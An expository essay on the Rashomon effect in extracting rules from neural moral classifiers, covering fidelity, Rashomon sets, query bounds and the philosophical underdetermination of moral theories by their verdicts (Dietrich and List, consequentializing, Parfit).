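# The Rashomon effect and the non-uniqueness of rules extracted from a moral classifier

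## Extracting rules from a moral classifier

A moral classifier is a trained model that takes a description of an act or a dilemma and returns a moral verdict, such as "wrong" or "permitted". When the model is a neural network, the verdict depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read a moral view directly from them. One way around this is rule extraction, which fits a short, explicit model, such as a list of if-then rules or a small decision tree, to the network's verdicts on many cases. The extracted rules can match those verdicts closely, but several quite different rule sets often match them about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, and it complicates any claim to have found the rules behind a network's verdicts.

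Moral classifiers vary widely in size. The philosopher Guarini (2013) trained one with 24 hidden units on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. In each case, Jack kills Jill or allows her to die, or Jill does the same to Jack, with some motive or consequence given. The network classifies the act as "permissible" or "impermissible". In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a network with about 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online collection of about 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. The network predicts which of two groups people would rather save, based on the type and number of characters in each. It matches the human answer in 77% of held-out dilemmas. No model could score perfectly on these data, because people give contradictory answers to the same dilemma.

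### How extraction works

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, a classic procedure that builds a decision tree from a network's answers alone. A decision tree sorts a case through a series of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a verdict at a "leaf". TREPAN first replaces the labels on the training cases with the network's own answers. It then grows the tree one question at a time, always at the branch where another question could most improve agreement with the network. To find that branch, it multiplies the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network still disagree, and picks the branch with the largest product.

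Few training cases reach the deeper branches of a tree, so the program generates new cases that belong on each branch and runs the network on those too. It gives each feature a random value, drawn at roughly the frequency that value has in the training data. Craven and Shavlik's experiments used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. A branch ends in a leaf once the network gives nearly all the cases on it the same answer. The whole tree also has a size limit to keep it readable, which they set at 15 questions.

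Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model agrees with the human labels, and fidelity is the share on which the extracted rules agree with the network, whether or not the network is right. Craven and Shavlik tried their method on four tasks, none of them moral: heart disease, votes in Congress and two problems in reading DNA. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. On one of the DNA tasks, the extracted tree agreed with the true labels more often (87.6% of test cases) than with the network it was imitating (85.7%).

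Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), who extracted trees from language models to look for gender bias about occupations, point out in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* that fidelity is the score that matters for describing a network. A rule set with high fidelity is also about as accurate as the network. If it agrees with a 77%-accurate network on 99% of cases, it must be between 76% and 78% accurate. But a rule set can be as accurate as the network and still have low fidelity. Two models that each match the human labels 77% of the time can disagree with each other on as many as 46% of cases, if their mistakes never coincide. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a later method for producing rule lists, singles out fidelity on the cases that the network gets wrong, because people use explanations for debugging. This score can also help identify a rule set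 that has merely learned the human labels, since such a rule set would do badly on it.

### The uncodifiability thesis

Many philosophers doubt that moral judgment can be reduced to rules. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that however carefully someone draws up a code of conduct, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike even its author as wrong. He held that the best moral generalisations "hold only for the most part". Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, states the uncodifiability thesis more formally, as the claim that nobody can fully spell out how moral properties depend on nonmoral ones, or give a finite list of the exceptions to moral principles. Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, discuss McDowell's argument in relation to machines. Jonathan Dancy, who rejects all moral principles, suggested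 (as Guarini recounts) that neural networks might show how a learner could come to tell right from wrong without them.

A short rule set that reproduced a good moral classifier almost perfectly would therefore be a weaker counterexample to McDowell's thesis than it seems. The network learned from human judgments, so rules that reproduce the network seem to codify those judgments too. But a classifier that is 77% accurate misses a good deal of what people judged, possibly including the very exceptions McDowell had in mind. And if the rules contain words such as "harm" or "deception", somebody still has to judge what counts as harm or deception, which a defender of the thesis will regard as the larger part of moral judgment. The Rashomon effect doesn't support McDowell, since codifying moral judgment takes only one rule set that works, but it does mean that a person who wants to present one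 of several working rule sets as *the* rules needs a reason to choose it over the others.

### Breiman's examples and the Rashomon set

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, took the name from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. His simplest example is linear regression, where an equation predicts a quantity by adding up weighted variables. If the equation uses five of 30 available variables, there are about 140,000 possible sets. Statisticians usually keep the equation with the smallest error, but many others may come within 1% of it. Breiman wrote out three to illustrate how little such equations need have in common. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and another 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation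 and −13.2 in the other. Someone who used the best equation to identify the important variables could therefore get a different answer from an equation with only slightly more error.

He had seen the same thing in decision trees and neural networks. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on test data. He also trained one small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rule extraction therefore has two sources of non-uniqueness, since many trees might imitate a given network and training might have produced many other networks. Goel and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with their moral classifier. The four configurations they report scored between 76.5% and 77.5%, and they kept one at 77.1%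 because it was easier to analyse than the highest-scoring one.

Statistical theory can partly explain why good models crowd together like this. To compare them at all, one first needs a cut-off. Let G be the class of rule sets under consideration, for example all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Let L(g) be the error, or loss, of a rule set g on the data, and let g* be a member of G with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

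{ g in G : L(g) ≤ L(g*) + ε }

or in words, every rule set in the class whose loss exceeds the lowest by no more than a tolerance ε. As the definition in Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, makes explicit, the set depends on the class of models, the data and the choice of loss. It can also depend on a starting point: Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure from a reference model that the analyst picks, where most others measure from the best one. The tolerance is a choice as well. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, advise keeping it small enough that the extra error makes little practical difference, and otherwise as large as possible, to leave more models to choose from.

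A researcher can score rules extracted from a moral classifier by their disagreement with the human labels (1 minus accuracy) or with the network (1 minus fidelity). Each loss has its own Rashomon set. Disagreement with the labels is the loss to use for finding which rules fit people's moral judgments, though the labels are noisy and cover only the cases the survey happened to include. For finding which rules fit the network, the loss to use is disagreement with the network. The evidence is much better here because a trained classifier of this sort gives the same answer to the same case every time, and a researcher can put any case to it.

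### Four rule sets for one network

Suppose a network judges acts by three features: whether the act does harm, whether the person affected consented, and whether it involves deception. It returns "wrong" if there is deception, or if there is harm without consent. The researcher sees only the verdicts, not this rule. An extraction might produce any of the following four rule sets.

- **A:** wrong if there is deception, or harm without consent; otherwise permitted.
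- **B:** go down a list and stop at the first line that applies. Deception: wrong. Consent: permitted. Harm: wrong. Anything else: permitted.
- **C:** wrong if there is no consent and there is harm or deception; otherwise permitted.
- **D:** wrong if there is harm or deception; otherwise permitted.

Three yes-or-no features make eight possible cases.

| Harm | Consent | Deception | Network | A | B | C | D |
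|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| no | no | yes | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| no | yes | no | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| no | yes | yes | wrong | wrong | wrong | **permitted** | wrong |
| yes | no | no | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
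| yes | yes | no | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted | **wrong** |
| yes | yes | yes | wrong | wrong | wrong | **permitted** | wrong |

Rules A and B match the network in every row. C fails only in the two rows that combine deception with consent. D fails only in the row with consented harm and no deception, such as a punch in a boxing match. The rules express very different moral positions. Under A and B, consent excuses harm but not deception, while under C it excuses both and under D it excuses neither.

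Suppose a sample contains no consented deception, and consented harm without deception makes up 1% of its cases. A, B and C match the network on every case, so their loss measured against it is 0. D disagrees with the network on 1% of cases, which gives it a loss of 0.01 and a fidelity of 99%. At a tolerance of 0.01, all four rule sets belong to the Rashomon set.

**Different forms of the same function.** A and B are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same verdict on every possible case. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, found that such duplicates are very common. For one dataset on re-arrest after prison, the Rashomon set held on average about 12,785 trees but only 2,135 distinct functions. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast mechanical test for identifying duplicates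 so that they can be removed. It looks for two paths, one in each tree, that the same case could follow to different verdicts. If no such pair exists, the trees are equivalent.

The form of a rule still matters, though. If an act is harmless and honest but nobody knows whether the person consented, A permits it immediately, while someone working down B's list gets stuck on consent at the second line, even though the answer would not change the verdict. The form also affects which features look important. McTavish and colleagues give two trees for the same two-variable rule, and a standard importance score rates one variable twice as high as the other in the first tree and half as high in the second. Someone reading B might well conclude that consent is the network's second most important feature, after deception, but the verdicts support that reading no more than one that puts harm second.

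A and C are different functions, but they give the same verdicts on this sample because it doesn't include the cases where they differ. McDowell, following Wittgenstein, makes a related point about a person who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Any run of correct answers is finite, so it is compatible with a later departure from the rule "add 2". With C, though, the missing cases are just two known rows of a table, and someone could check them.

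**Nearly equal error.** D disagrees with the network on 1% of the sample, and it stays in the Rashomon set only because the analyst tolerates that much error. This can be reasonable, since D is the shortest of the four rules. Many algorithms build a preference for short rules into the loss. McTavish and colleagues, for instance, add a penalty of 0.01 for each leaf of a tree. As trees, D has three leaves, while A and B need four, so on this sample D scores 0.01 + 0.03 and A scores 0 + 0.04, and they tie for best. D's 99% fidelity also depends on how often each case appears in the sample. If all eight cases were equally common, its fidelity would be 87.5%.

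### What querying the network settles

A single query about consented deception is enough to rule out C, because the network returns "wrong" where C gives "permitted". TREPAN might well generate such a case on its own, because it picks the value of each feature separately and so can produce combinations that never occurred in the data. The fidelity score might still not reflect the difference. Craven and Shavlik compute it on held-out test cases, as does *NN2Rules*, and if those contain no consented deception either, C scores 100%.

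D's error is harder to find with random queries. If only 1% of cases expose it, there is a 37% chance that 100 random queries will miss them all and D will look perfect. Ozaki and colleagues use a branch of learning theory to calculate how many queries are enough. The simplest textbook version assumes a finite class of N possible functions that includes the network's own. After at least (1/η) × ln(N/δ) random queries, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every function in the class that matches all the answers has a fidelity of at least 1 − η. Three yes-or-no features allow 256 functions, so 855 queries give 95% confidence of at least 99% fidelity. The guarantee applies to every function that matches all the answers, and it gives no reason to choose between two ways of writing the same function.

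A and B therefore both remain, however many queries anyone makes. Guarini had a similar problem with his own network, which classed killing to free oneself from an imposed burden as impermissible. The killing could count against the act and outweigh the freedom, which counts in its favour, or the combination could count against the act as an indivisible whole. When he tested the parts separately, the network classed killing alone as impermissible and the burden with a blank in place of the killing as permissible. He thought this favoured the weighing account, but he granted that the other was still logically possible, and he went on to examine the hidden units. We cannot tell from verdicts alone what it would mean for a network to use one of two equivalent rules.

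Even the case against C applies only to the network that was queried. If the training data contained no consented deception, the human labels did not determine the network's answer about it. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes experiments in which D'Amour and his colleagues trained several copies of the same system, usually changing only the random starting weights. They did this for image classifiers, medical imaging, language models and clinical risk prediction. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test data. On "stress tests" outside it, such as pixelated images or a change in the gender of a pronoun, their results varied far more, sometimes by a factor of ten. D'Amour compares this to a lack of identification in causal inference, where the data are compatible with several causal models. Another training run on the same moral judgments could have produced a network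 that classifies consented deception as permissible, and querying that network would have removed A and B and kept C.

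## The statistical theory of why many rule sets fit

A sample of verdicts leaves the verdicts on all other cases open, and the number of ways to fill them in grows extremely fast. If n yes-or-no features describe an act, there are 2^n possible cases. A function can assign either of two verdicts to each case, which makes 2^(2^n) functions. A sample of m distinct cases fixes m of the verdicts, so the number of functions that fit the sample perfectly is

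2^(2^n − m)

In the example with harm, consent and deception, the sample lacked two of the eight cases, so four functions fitted it. With ten features and 500 distinct cases, 2^524 functions fit, or about 5 × 10^157. Each new distinct case halves that number, so only one function is left once the remaining 524 cases have been added.

Nearly all of these functions are useless as rules because they take too long to write down. No notation could express more than one in 16 million of them in under 500 binary digits. A limit on length therefore excludes most of them. For example, rule sets could be limited to the form "wrong if any of these conditions holds, otherwise permitted", with at most three conditions that each mention one or two features. Ten features then give 200 possible conditions and 1,333,501 rule sets. By the query formula from the three-feature example, 342 random queries are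 enough for 95% confidence that every such rule set matching all the answers has a fidelity of at least 95%.

Three short conditions may well be too few to match a network the size of Goel and colleagues' classifier on every input. If so, every rule set in the class is imperfect, and the researcher has to choose among them.

In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into three kinds: statistical (finite samples and noise), structural (non-convex objectives and unobserved variables) and procedural (imperfect search and restricted model classes). Parikh writes about models fitted to data and doesn't discuss rule extraction, so applying these categories to a network that can be queried any number of times without noise is a further inference.

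### Finite samples and noise

With few labelled cases, rule sets that differ in their true error can have nearly the same error on the sample. A standard bound, which also appears in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, limits the gap between sample error and true error. For N rule sets and m random cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule set's sample error is within √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m) of its true error. For the 1.3 million short rule sets and 500 cases, this margin is 13 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 2,000 cases, it is just under 7.

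Noise in the labels also brings the error rates of rule sets closer together. If each label has a probability ρ of being flipped, a rule set with true error L will have an error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L against the noisy labels. When ρ is 20%, two rule sets with true errors of 5% and 10% have errors of 23% and 26% against the noisy labels, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. At a tolerance of four points, the noise adds the worse rule set to the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove more generally that random label flips cannot shrink the set of models whose true error is near the best.

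This depends on judging models relative to the best one, whose own error rises with the noise. *Data as a Lever* (2025) argues that the standard for a good model should stay fixed across versions of the same dataset, and that more overlap between the classes then makes the Rashomon set smaller. The two rule sets above show the same reversal. If a good model must be at least 75% accurate, both qualify without noise, but only the better one qualifies with noise.

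Neither cause survives unlimited queries to a network that always gives the same answer to the same case. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, study what remains when the queries are limited, which is that different random batches of queries to one model can lead to different rule sets. They distinguish this from uncertainty about the model itself, which only more training data can reduce. For a repeat of the extraction to prefer the same one of two rule sets, the number of queries must exceed

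2z²σ² / d²

where d is the gap between their average losses, σ² is the variance of that difference from case to case, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose two rule sets disagree with each other on 10% of cases, and one has a fidelity one percentage point higher. About 5,400 queries are enough. If the gap is a tenth of a point, it takes about 541,000.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained to predict whether breast masses were malignant. They ran each extraction 100 times. With 1,000 queries, the most common tree appeared in 44 runs, and with up to 100,000 queries it appeared in all of them. They also extracted ordered lists of rules. The most common list with 1,000 queries appeared in 21 runs, but in only one with up to 100,000. A list with the same three conditions in a different order rose from 19 runs to 94. A researcher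 who extracted a single list using 1,000 queries would probably have reported one that rarely appeared when more queries were used.

### Non-convexity and unobserved variables

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove structural causes. One is non-convexity, which means that a network's training loss can have many separate low points. Where training ends depends partly on where it starts. This helps explain why another training run could have produced a different moral classifier, but once a network is trained, non-convexity doesn't change its verdicts.

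Some of these low points are the same function with its parts rearranged. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves every verdict unchanged. Guarini's network had a layer of 24 units, which can be ordered in 24! or about 6 × 10^23 ways. Rule sets also have equivalent forms, such as A and B, which no query can tell apart, but one can still choose between them by convention. McTavish and colleagues rewrite each tree as a list of sufficient conditions and remove redundant parts, so that equivalent trees should end up the same. Under this convention, B becomes A. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* shows that their method can misjudge equivalence unless two constraints hold, one of which may be hard to guarantee.

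Missing information is the other structural cause. Parikh's main example is estimating the effect of a medical treatment from ordinary records. If something unrecorded influenced both who got the treatment and who recovered, the records are compatible with several different effects, and more records won't show which is correct. Moral surveys can have the same problem, since people may respond to things the survey didn't record.

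A network has no hidden influences of this kind as long as the rules use all of its inputs, but often they don't. Suppose the network takes a written description, while the rules mention only harm, consent and deception. Two descriptions with the same three features can then get different verdicts, perhaps because one of them involves a child. To someone fitting the rules, this looks like noise. Say that one combination of the three features covers 10% of all cases, and the network returns "wrong" for 55% of those. A rule set that classes the combination as wrong then misclassifies 4.5% of all cases there, and one that classes it as permissible misclassifies 5.5%. The difference is only one percentage point, whereas it would be ten if the network always returned "wrong". More queries would give a more precise estimate of the 55% but wouldn't change it. The researcher would have to add the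 missing feature to the rules, which would probably make them longer.

### Greedy search and short rules

Parikh's procedural causes include everything random about training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. These are fixed once the network is trained, but extracting rules from it has procedural causes too. Most tree-building programs are greedy, meaning that they pick the best question at each step and never revise that choice. Parikh cites evidence that CART, a greedy program, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set of the best small trees.

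With enough queries, a greedy procedure can still converge to a single tree. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate new cases to query, as TREPAN does, and draw them from an estimate of the training distribution. At each step, their program adds the question that most reduces a measure of how mixed the verdicts on a branch are. They prove that the extracted tree converges to the "exact greedy tree", which is the tree this procedure would build from infinitely many cases. For any level of agreement with that tree and any level of confidence short of 100%, some finite number of samples is enough.

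Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree converges to the exact greedy tree, but the proof assumes that the best question at each step is unique, so it can't be evidence that the tree is unique. They think exact ties are very unlikely in practice, which seems reasonable. Their shorter workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), instead requires the exact greedy tree to be "well defined". Even without ties, the tree is unique only for a given greedy procedure, measure of how mixed the verdicts are, distribution of cases and tree size. It also need not match the model it came from, because converging to the greedy tree doesn't guarantee agreement with the model.

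The theorem also doesn't give the number of samples needed, and near-ties can make it very large. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees for a model of diabetes risk, any two trees matched on an average of 52% of corresponding questions at 2,000 samples, and 67% at 20,000. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) extracted five-level trees 100 times from one forest trained on simulated data. They got the same tree every time only when they allowed up to a million generated cases per question. On real data from a depression questionnaire, with up to 500,000 cases per question, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. They warn that an extracted tree may depend more on the particular cases used to build it than on the model.

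Unstable trees can still consistently reveal an important flaw in a model. In one test in the workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues trained models to predict whether cancer would return within 24 months, and included an invalid input, the time until it returned, which reveals the answer. They extracted ten trees, each using a different random split of the data. The invalid input appeared in all ten trees but was the top question in only six.

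The restriction to short rules remains even with perfect search and unlimited queries. If the class of short rules includes the network's function, exactly one function has zero error over all possible cases. If it doesn't, Parikh notes that several approximations may do about equally well. The best of these can change with the mix of cases, just as D's fidelity did. The description also depends on the chosen format. Zhou, Xu and Hooker obtained a stable tree, a fairly stable rule list and a fairly stable formula from the same forest, and these three descriptions differed even though they relied on similar features. The restriction to short rules is probably the most important cause of multiplicity in rule extraction, since people want short rules because the network is too complicated to read.

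### How far two faithful rule sets can differ

The limit on disagreement between two equally accurate models also applies to two rule sets with equal fidelity to the network. Wherever the rule sets differ, at least one of them must disagree with the network. If each disagrees with the network on a share e of cases, they can therefore differ from each other on at most a share 2e, which happens when their errors never overlap. Two rule sets with 95% fidelity can differ on up to 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, they would differ on 9.5%.

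All of this disagreement can fall in one morally important category. If 10% of the cases involve deception, two rule sets with 95% fidelity could give opposite verdicts on every one of them, with each matching the network on half. Twenty rule sets with 95% fidelity could each err on a different 5% of the cases, leaving no case on which all twenty agree.

The bound guarantees close agreement at a small tolerance ε only when e*, the lowest error in the class, is also small. Two members of the Rashomon set can disagree on up to 2(e* + ε) of cases. If some rule set in the class matches the network perfectly, e* is zero, and the maximum disagreement falls to zero as the tolerance does. If the best short rule set has only 93% fidelity, two rule sets that tie for best could differ on up to 14% of cases even at zero tolerance.

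### The Rashomon ratio and simple models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr treat having many good models as useful, because it makes a simple one easier to find. They measure it with the Rashomon ratio, the share of a model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. This share is calculated by counting models in a finite class and by comparing volumes in a continuous one. With three yes-or-no features, all eight cases equally common and a tolerance of 12.5%, the Rashomon set contains the network's own function and the eight functions that differ from it in one case. The ratio is 9/256, or 3.5%.

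The argument starts from a large class of complex models that contains a smaller class of simple ones. If many models in the large class are good and the simple ones are well spread among them, at least one simple model is likely to be good too. With 100,000 simple models drawn at random from the large class, this is more than 99% likely even if only 0.0053% of the large class is good, a share called the Rashomon ratio. Random drawing is artificial, so a more realistic version of the argument rests instead on the assumptions that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that close models have similar losses. If the Rashomon set, which is the set of good models, has room for many well-separated models, it must then include many simple ones.

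They also estimated the ratio for 38 datasets, using decision trees with seven levels of questions and a tolerance of 5%. Where the ratio was largest, five standard learning methods of varying complexity performed within about five points of one another. But even the largest ratios were only around 10^−37 or 10^−38 per cent. (Parikh describes them as above 10%, which doesn't match the paper.) They are more than 30 orders of magnitude below 0.0053%, so the calculation with 100,000 random models offers no assurance for such data. The case for simple models therefore has to rest on the assumption about close neighbours and on the pattern across the datasets. The methods also performed alike on some datasets with far smaller ratios, so similar performance doesn't imply a large ratio.

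Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this argument against Breiman. Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complex, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin replies that a strong Rashomon effect removes the conflict, because a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She suspects that by "simple" Breiman meant only linear models and CART trees. CART never optimises a tree as a whole, so its failure to find an accurate small tree doesn't show that none exists. Her definition of simplicity includes optimised trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable.

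Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, had made much the same objection in a comment on Breiman's original paper. All his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm, at least for noisy tabular data.

Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for problems where each input has one definite answer, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Complex networks dominate on such problems. This distinction matters for moral classifiers, which she doesn't discuss. Human moral judgments are noisy, so a short rule set may well predict them about as accurately as a network does. But her argument gives much less reason to expect a short rule set with high fidelity to the network, because the network's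 own verdicts aren't noisy.

### The limits of the theory

In theory, many rule sets should have similar fidelity whenever short rules can only approximate the network. There should be fewer when the class of rules includes the network's function, the tolerance is small and the queries are plentiful. The number for a real moral classifier depends on the network, the features and the class of rules, and researchers have to count or estimate it.

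Even a count of the good models wouldn't show how much they disagree. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks on standard classification tasks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Compared with varying the order of the training data, varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks often disagreed on more cases.

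## Moral theories that differ but give the same verdicts

Rule sets A and B gave the same verdict on every combination of harm, consent and deception, so they seemed to differ only in form. Moral theories can also agree on every verdict and still differ in substance, because philosophers want a moral theory to explain why acts are wrong as well as identify which ones are. A utilitarian and a Kantian might condemn the same lies, the utilitarian because the lies leave people worse off overall and the Kantian because they treat somebody merely as a means.

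Moral theories can differ in their reasons but give the same verdicts about which acts are permissible. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content, where a theory's deontic content is its set of verdicts. They represent a theory's reasons separately from its verdicts, then work out what someone who knew all the verdicts could infer about the reasons.

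### Which properties matter, and how

A context K is a situation in which somebody has to choose, and [K] is the set of options open to them. A theory's verdicts form a "rightness function" R, which picks out the permissible options R(K) in each context. Behind the verdicts is a "reasons structure" with two parts. One specifies which properties matter in each context. The other is a weighing relation, ⊵, between sets of properties, where S ⊵ T means that S outweighs T or ties with it. If N(x, K) is the set of properties of option x that matter in context K, then

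R(K) = { x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K] }

or in words, an option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every option available. For a utilitarian, the only relevant properties are levels of total welfare, and a higher level outweighs a lower one.

Some properties of an option are the same in every context, such as whether a dish is vegetarian. Others depend on the context too, such as whether a dish is the most fattening on the menu. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if only the first kind of property ever matters. They call it universalist if the same properties matter in every context, and relativist if they don't.

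Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose between two outcomes. In the first, Ann's welfare is 5 and Ben's is 1, and in the second, Ann's is 2 and Ben's is 4. Ethical egoism requires Ann to choose the first and Ben the second. Dietrich and List give two reasons structures for egoism. In one, Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Ben's matters when Ben does. This version is relativist but consequentialist, since Ann's welfare in an outcome is the same whoever chooses it. In the other, the chooser's own welfare matters in every context, so this version is universalist. It is not consequentialist, because the first outcome gives the chooser 5 if Ann is choosing and 1 if Ben is. The two versions give the same verdict on every possible choice, so we could not tell from any list of verdicts which one an egoist holds.

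The same conversion works for every relativist theory in their framework. Any set of verdicts with a reasons structure also has a universalist one, though the universalist version may have to count context-dependent properties. So we can never tell from verdicts alone that a theory is relativist.

A theory's verdicts can show that it isn't consequentialist, as long as the description of the options stays fixed. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which politeness forbids a dinner guest from taking the biggest slice of cake. A guest offered a big, a medium and a small slice may take the medium or the small one, but a guest offered only the medium and the small must take the small one. The first verdict requires the medium and small slices to rank equally, and the second requires the small one to rank higher, so no single ranking of the slices can produce both.

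Someone could still save the ranking by treating "the medium slice when there was a bigger one" and "the medium slice when it was the biggest" as different options. This always works if each option's description includes its whole context, because no option then occurs in more than one context. But the resulting ranking is just the verdicts in another form, and Dietrich and List consider it uninformative.

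They ask the same question about several other attributes, always assuming that the verdicts have at least one reasons structure.

| Type of theory | Condition | Available for every set of verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Universalist | The same properties matter in every context | Yes |
| Consequentialist | Only properties of the options themselves matter | Only by redescribing the options |
| Agent-neutral (first definition) | Which properties matter doesn't vary with the chooser | Yes |
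| Agent-neutral (second definition) | No relevant property depends on who the chooser is | No |
| Monistic | Each option has exactly one relevant property | Only by redrawing the properties |
| Atomistic | Adding the same new properties to two sets never changes their ranking | Only by redrawing the properties |
| Teleological | The weighing relation is transitive and reflexive, like "at least as good as" | Not with a fixed list of properties |

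Several of these answers depend on which properties can count as relevant. If any property can count, every set of verdicts has a reasons structure, such as one in which the only relevant property of an option is being that option in that context. Dietrich and List conclude that a philosopher has to commit to a list of admissible properties, at least provisionally, before the question is worth asking. Someone extracting rules from a classifier makes a similar commitment by choosing the features.

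### Consequentializing

Some philosophers want to restate every plausible moral theory in consequentialist form, a project known as consequentializing. *Going Algorithmic* (Baumann, 2025) traces the project to a recipe that Jamie Dreier published in 1993. The recipe is to take whatever features of an act the original theory treats as relevant and build them into the act's consequences. For example, if breaking promises is wrong under the original theory, the consequentialist version counts the fact that a promise was broken as a bad consequence of the act. Douglas Portmore's Deontic Equivalence Thesis holds that every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts.

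The recipe needs a second step, because many theories require people to keep their own promises even when breaking one would help others keep theirs. Suppose Paul could help Rita keep two promises by breaking one of his own. If all kept promises are equally good, a consequentialist must tell Paul to break his. Giving Paul's promise extra value solves this case, but then Rita would have to break her promises whenever that helped Paul keep his. Consequentializers therefore rank outcomes separately for each person, and each person's keeping their own promise counts as better relative to that person. Being better relative to Paul doesn't mean being better for Paul, who may be much worse off for keeping his promise.

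Dietrich and List's definition of consequentialism excludes a separate ranking for each person, because such a ranking depends on who is choosing. They point out that even a definition broadened to allow these rankings would exclude the cake rule, which depends on what else is on offer. If the definition were broadened again to admit every property that depends on context, every theory with a reasons structure would count as consequentialist, and the label would no longer distinguish between them.

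A deontologist, who holds that duties don't derive from good outcomes, could also copy a consequentialist's verdicts by writing down a command for each. Shelly Kagan dismissed such a result as a shopping list. Baumann thinks deontologists can do better by using general duties that outweigh one another in different circumstances, then adding their own explanation of what makes acts right. Portmore suggests one for Kantians, who could insist that whatever a utilitarian counts as relevant affects whether we treat humanity as an end in itself. If the copying works in both directions, every remotely plausible theory has a rival that gives the same verdicts but explains them differently.

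Some philosophers think such a success would show that everyone is really a consequentialist. Campbell Brown replies that building a consequentialist copy of a theory doesn't make the original consequentialist, just as building a blue replica of a red house doesn't turn the red house blue. He also thinks consequentialism would be empty if it could match any verdicts. Dreier thinks the twins are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. He argues that calling an outcome good adds nothing of substance to the verdicts about what to choose.

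Baumann objects that the first two readings treat a moral theory as a device for producing verdicts and ignore its explanations. He takes Dreier more seriously because Dreier gives a reason to think the explanations don't really differ. But that reason concerns the word "good", so it seems to apply less well to a disagreement between a Kantian and a contractualist, neither of whom has to explain rightness by the goodness of outcomes.

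### Parfit's convergence

Derek Parfit argued for a similar equivalence without a recipe. In *On What Matters* (2011), he looked for the best version of each of three traditions. His Kantian follows the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. His consequentialist follows the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. His contractualist, who bases morality on what people could agree to, follows the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that these are the same principles. The step from Kantianism to consequentialism relies on his view that everyone has impartial reasons to want the best outcome, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh them. Many critics reject that view, and some deny that his version of Kantianism stays close to the Kantian tradition.

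Parfit compared the three traditions to people climbing one mountain from different sides, and he hoped that their agreement would support the belief in moral truth. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, accepts that the traditions converge but denies that this settles the dispute between them, because they give the same verdicts about which acts are right but incompatible explanations of why. He compares this to the underdetermination of scientific theories, where rival theories account for the same observations, and he interprets consequentializing in the same way.

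Parfit also suggested combining the three into a single "Triple Theory". Under this theory, an act is wrong if and only if a principle that meets all three descriptions forbids it. Baumann (2021), in *In Search of the Trinity*, objects that if there are still three theories, their verdicts give no reason to prefer one, and if there is only one, Parfit has given up on reconciling the traditions.

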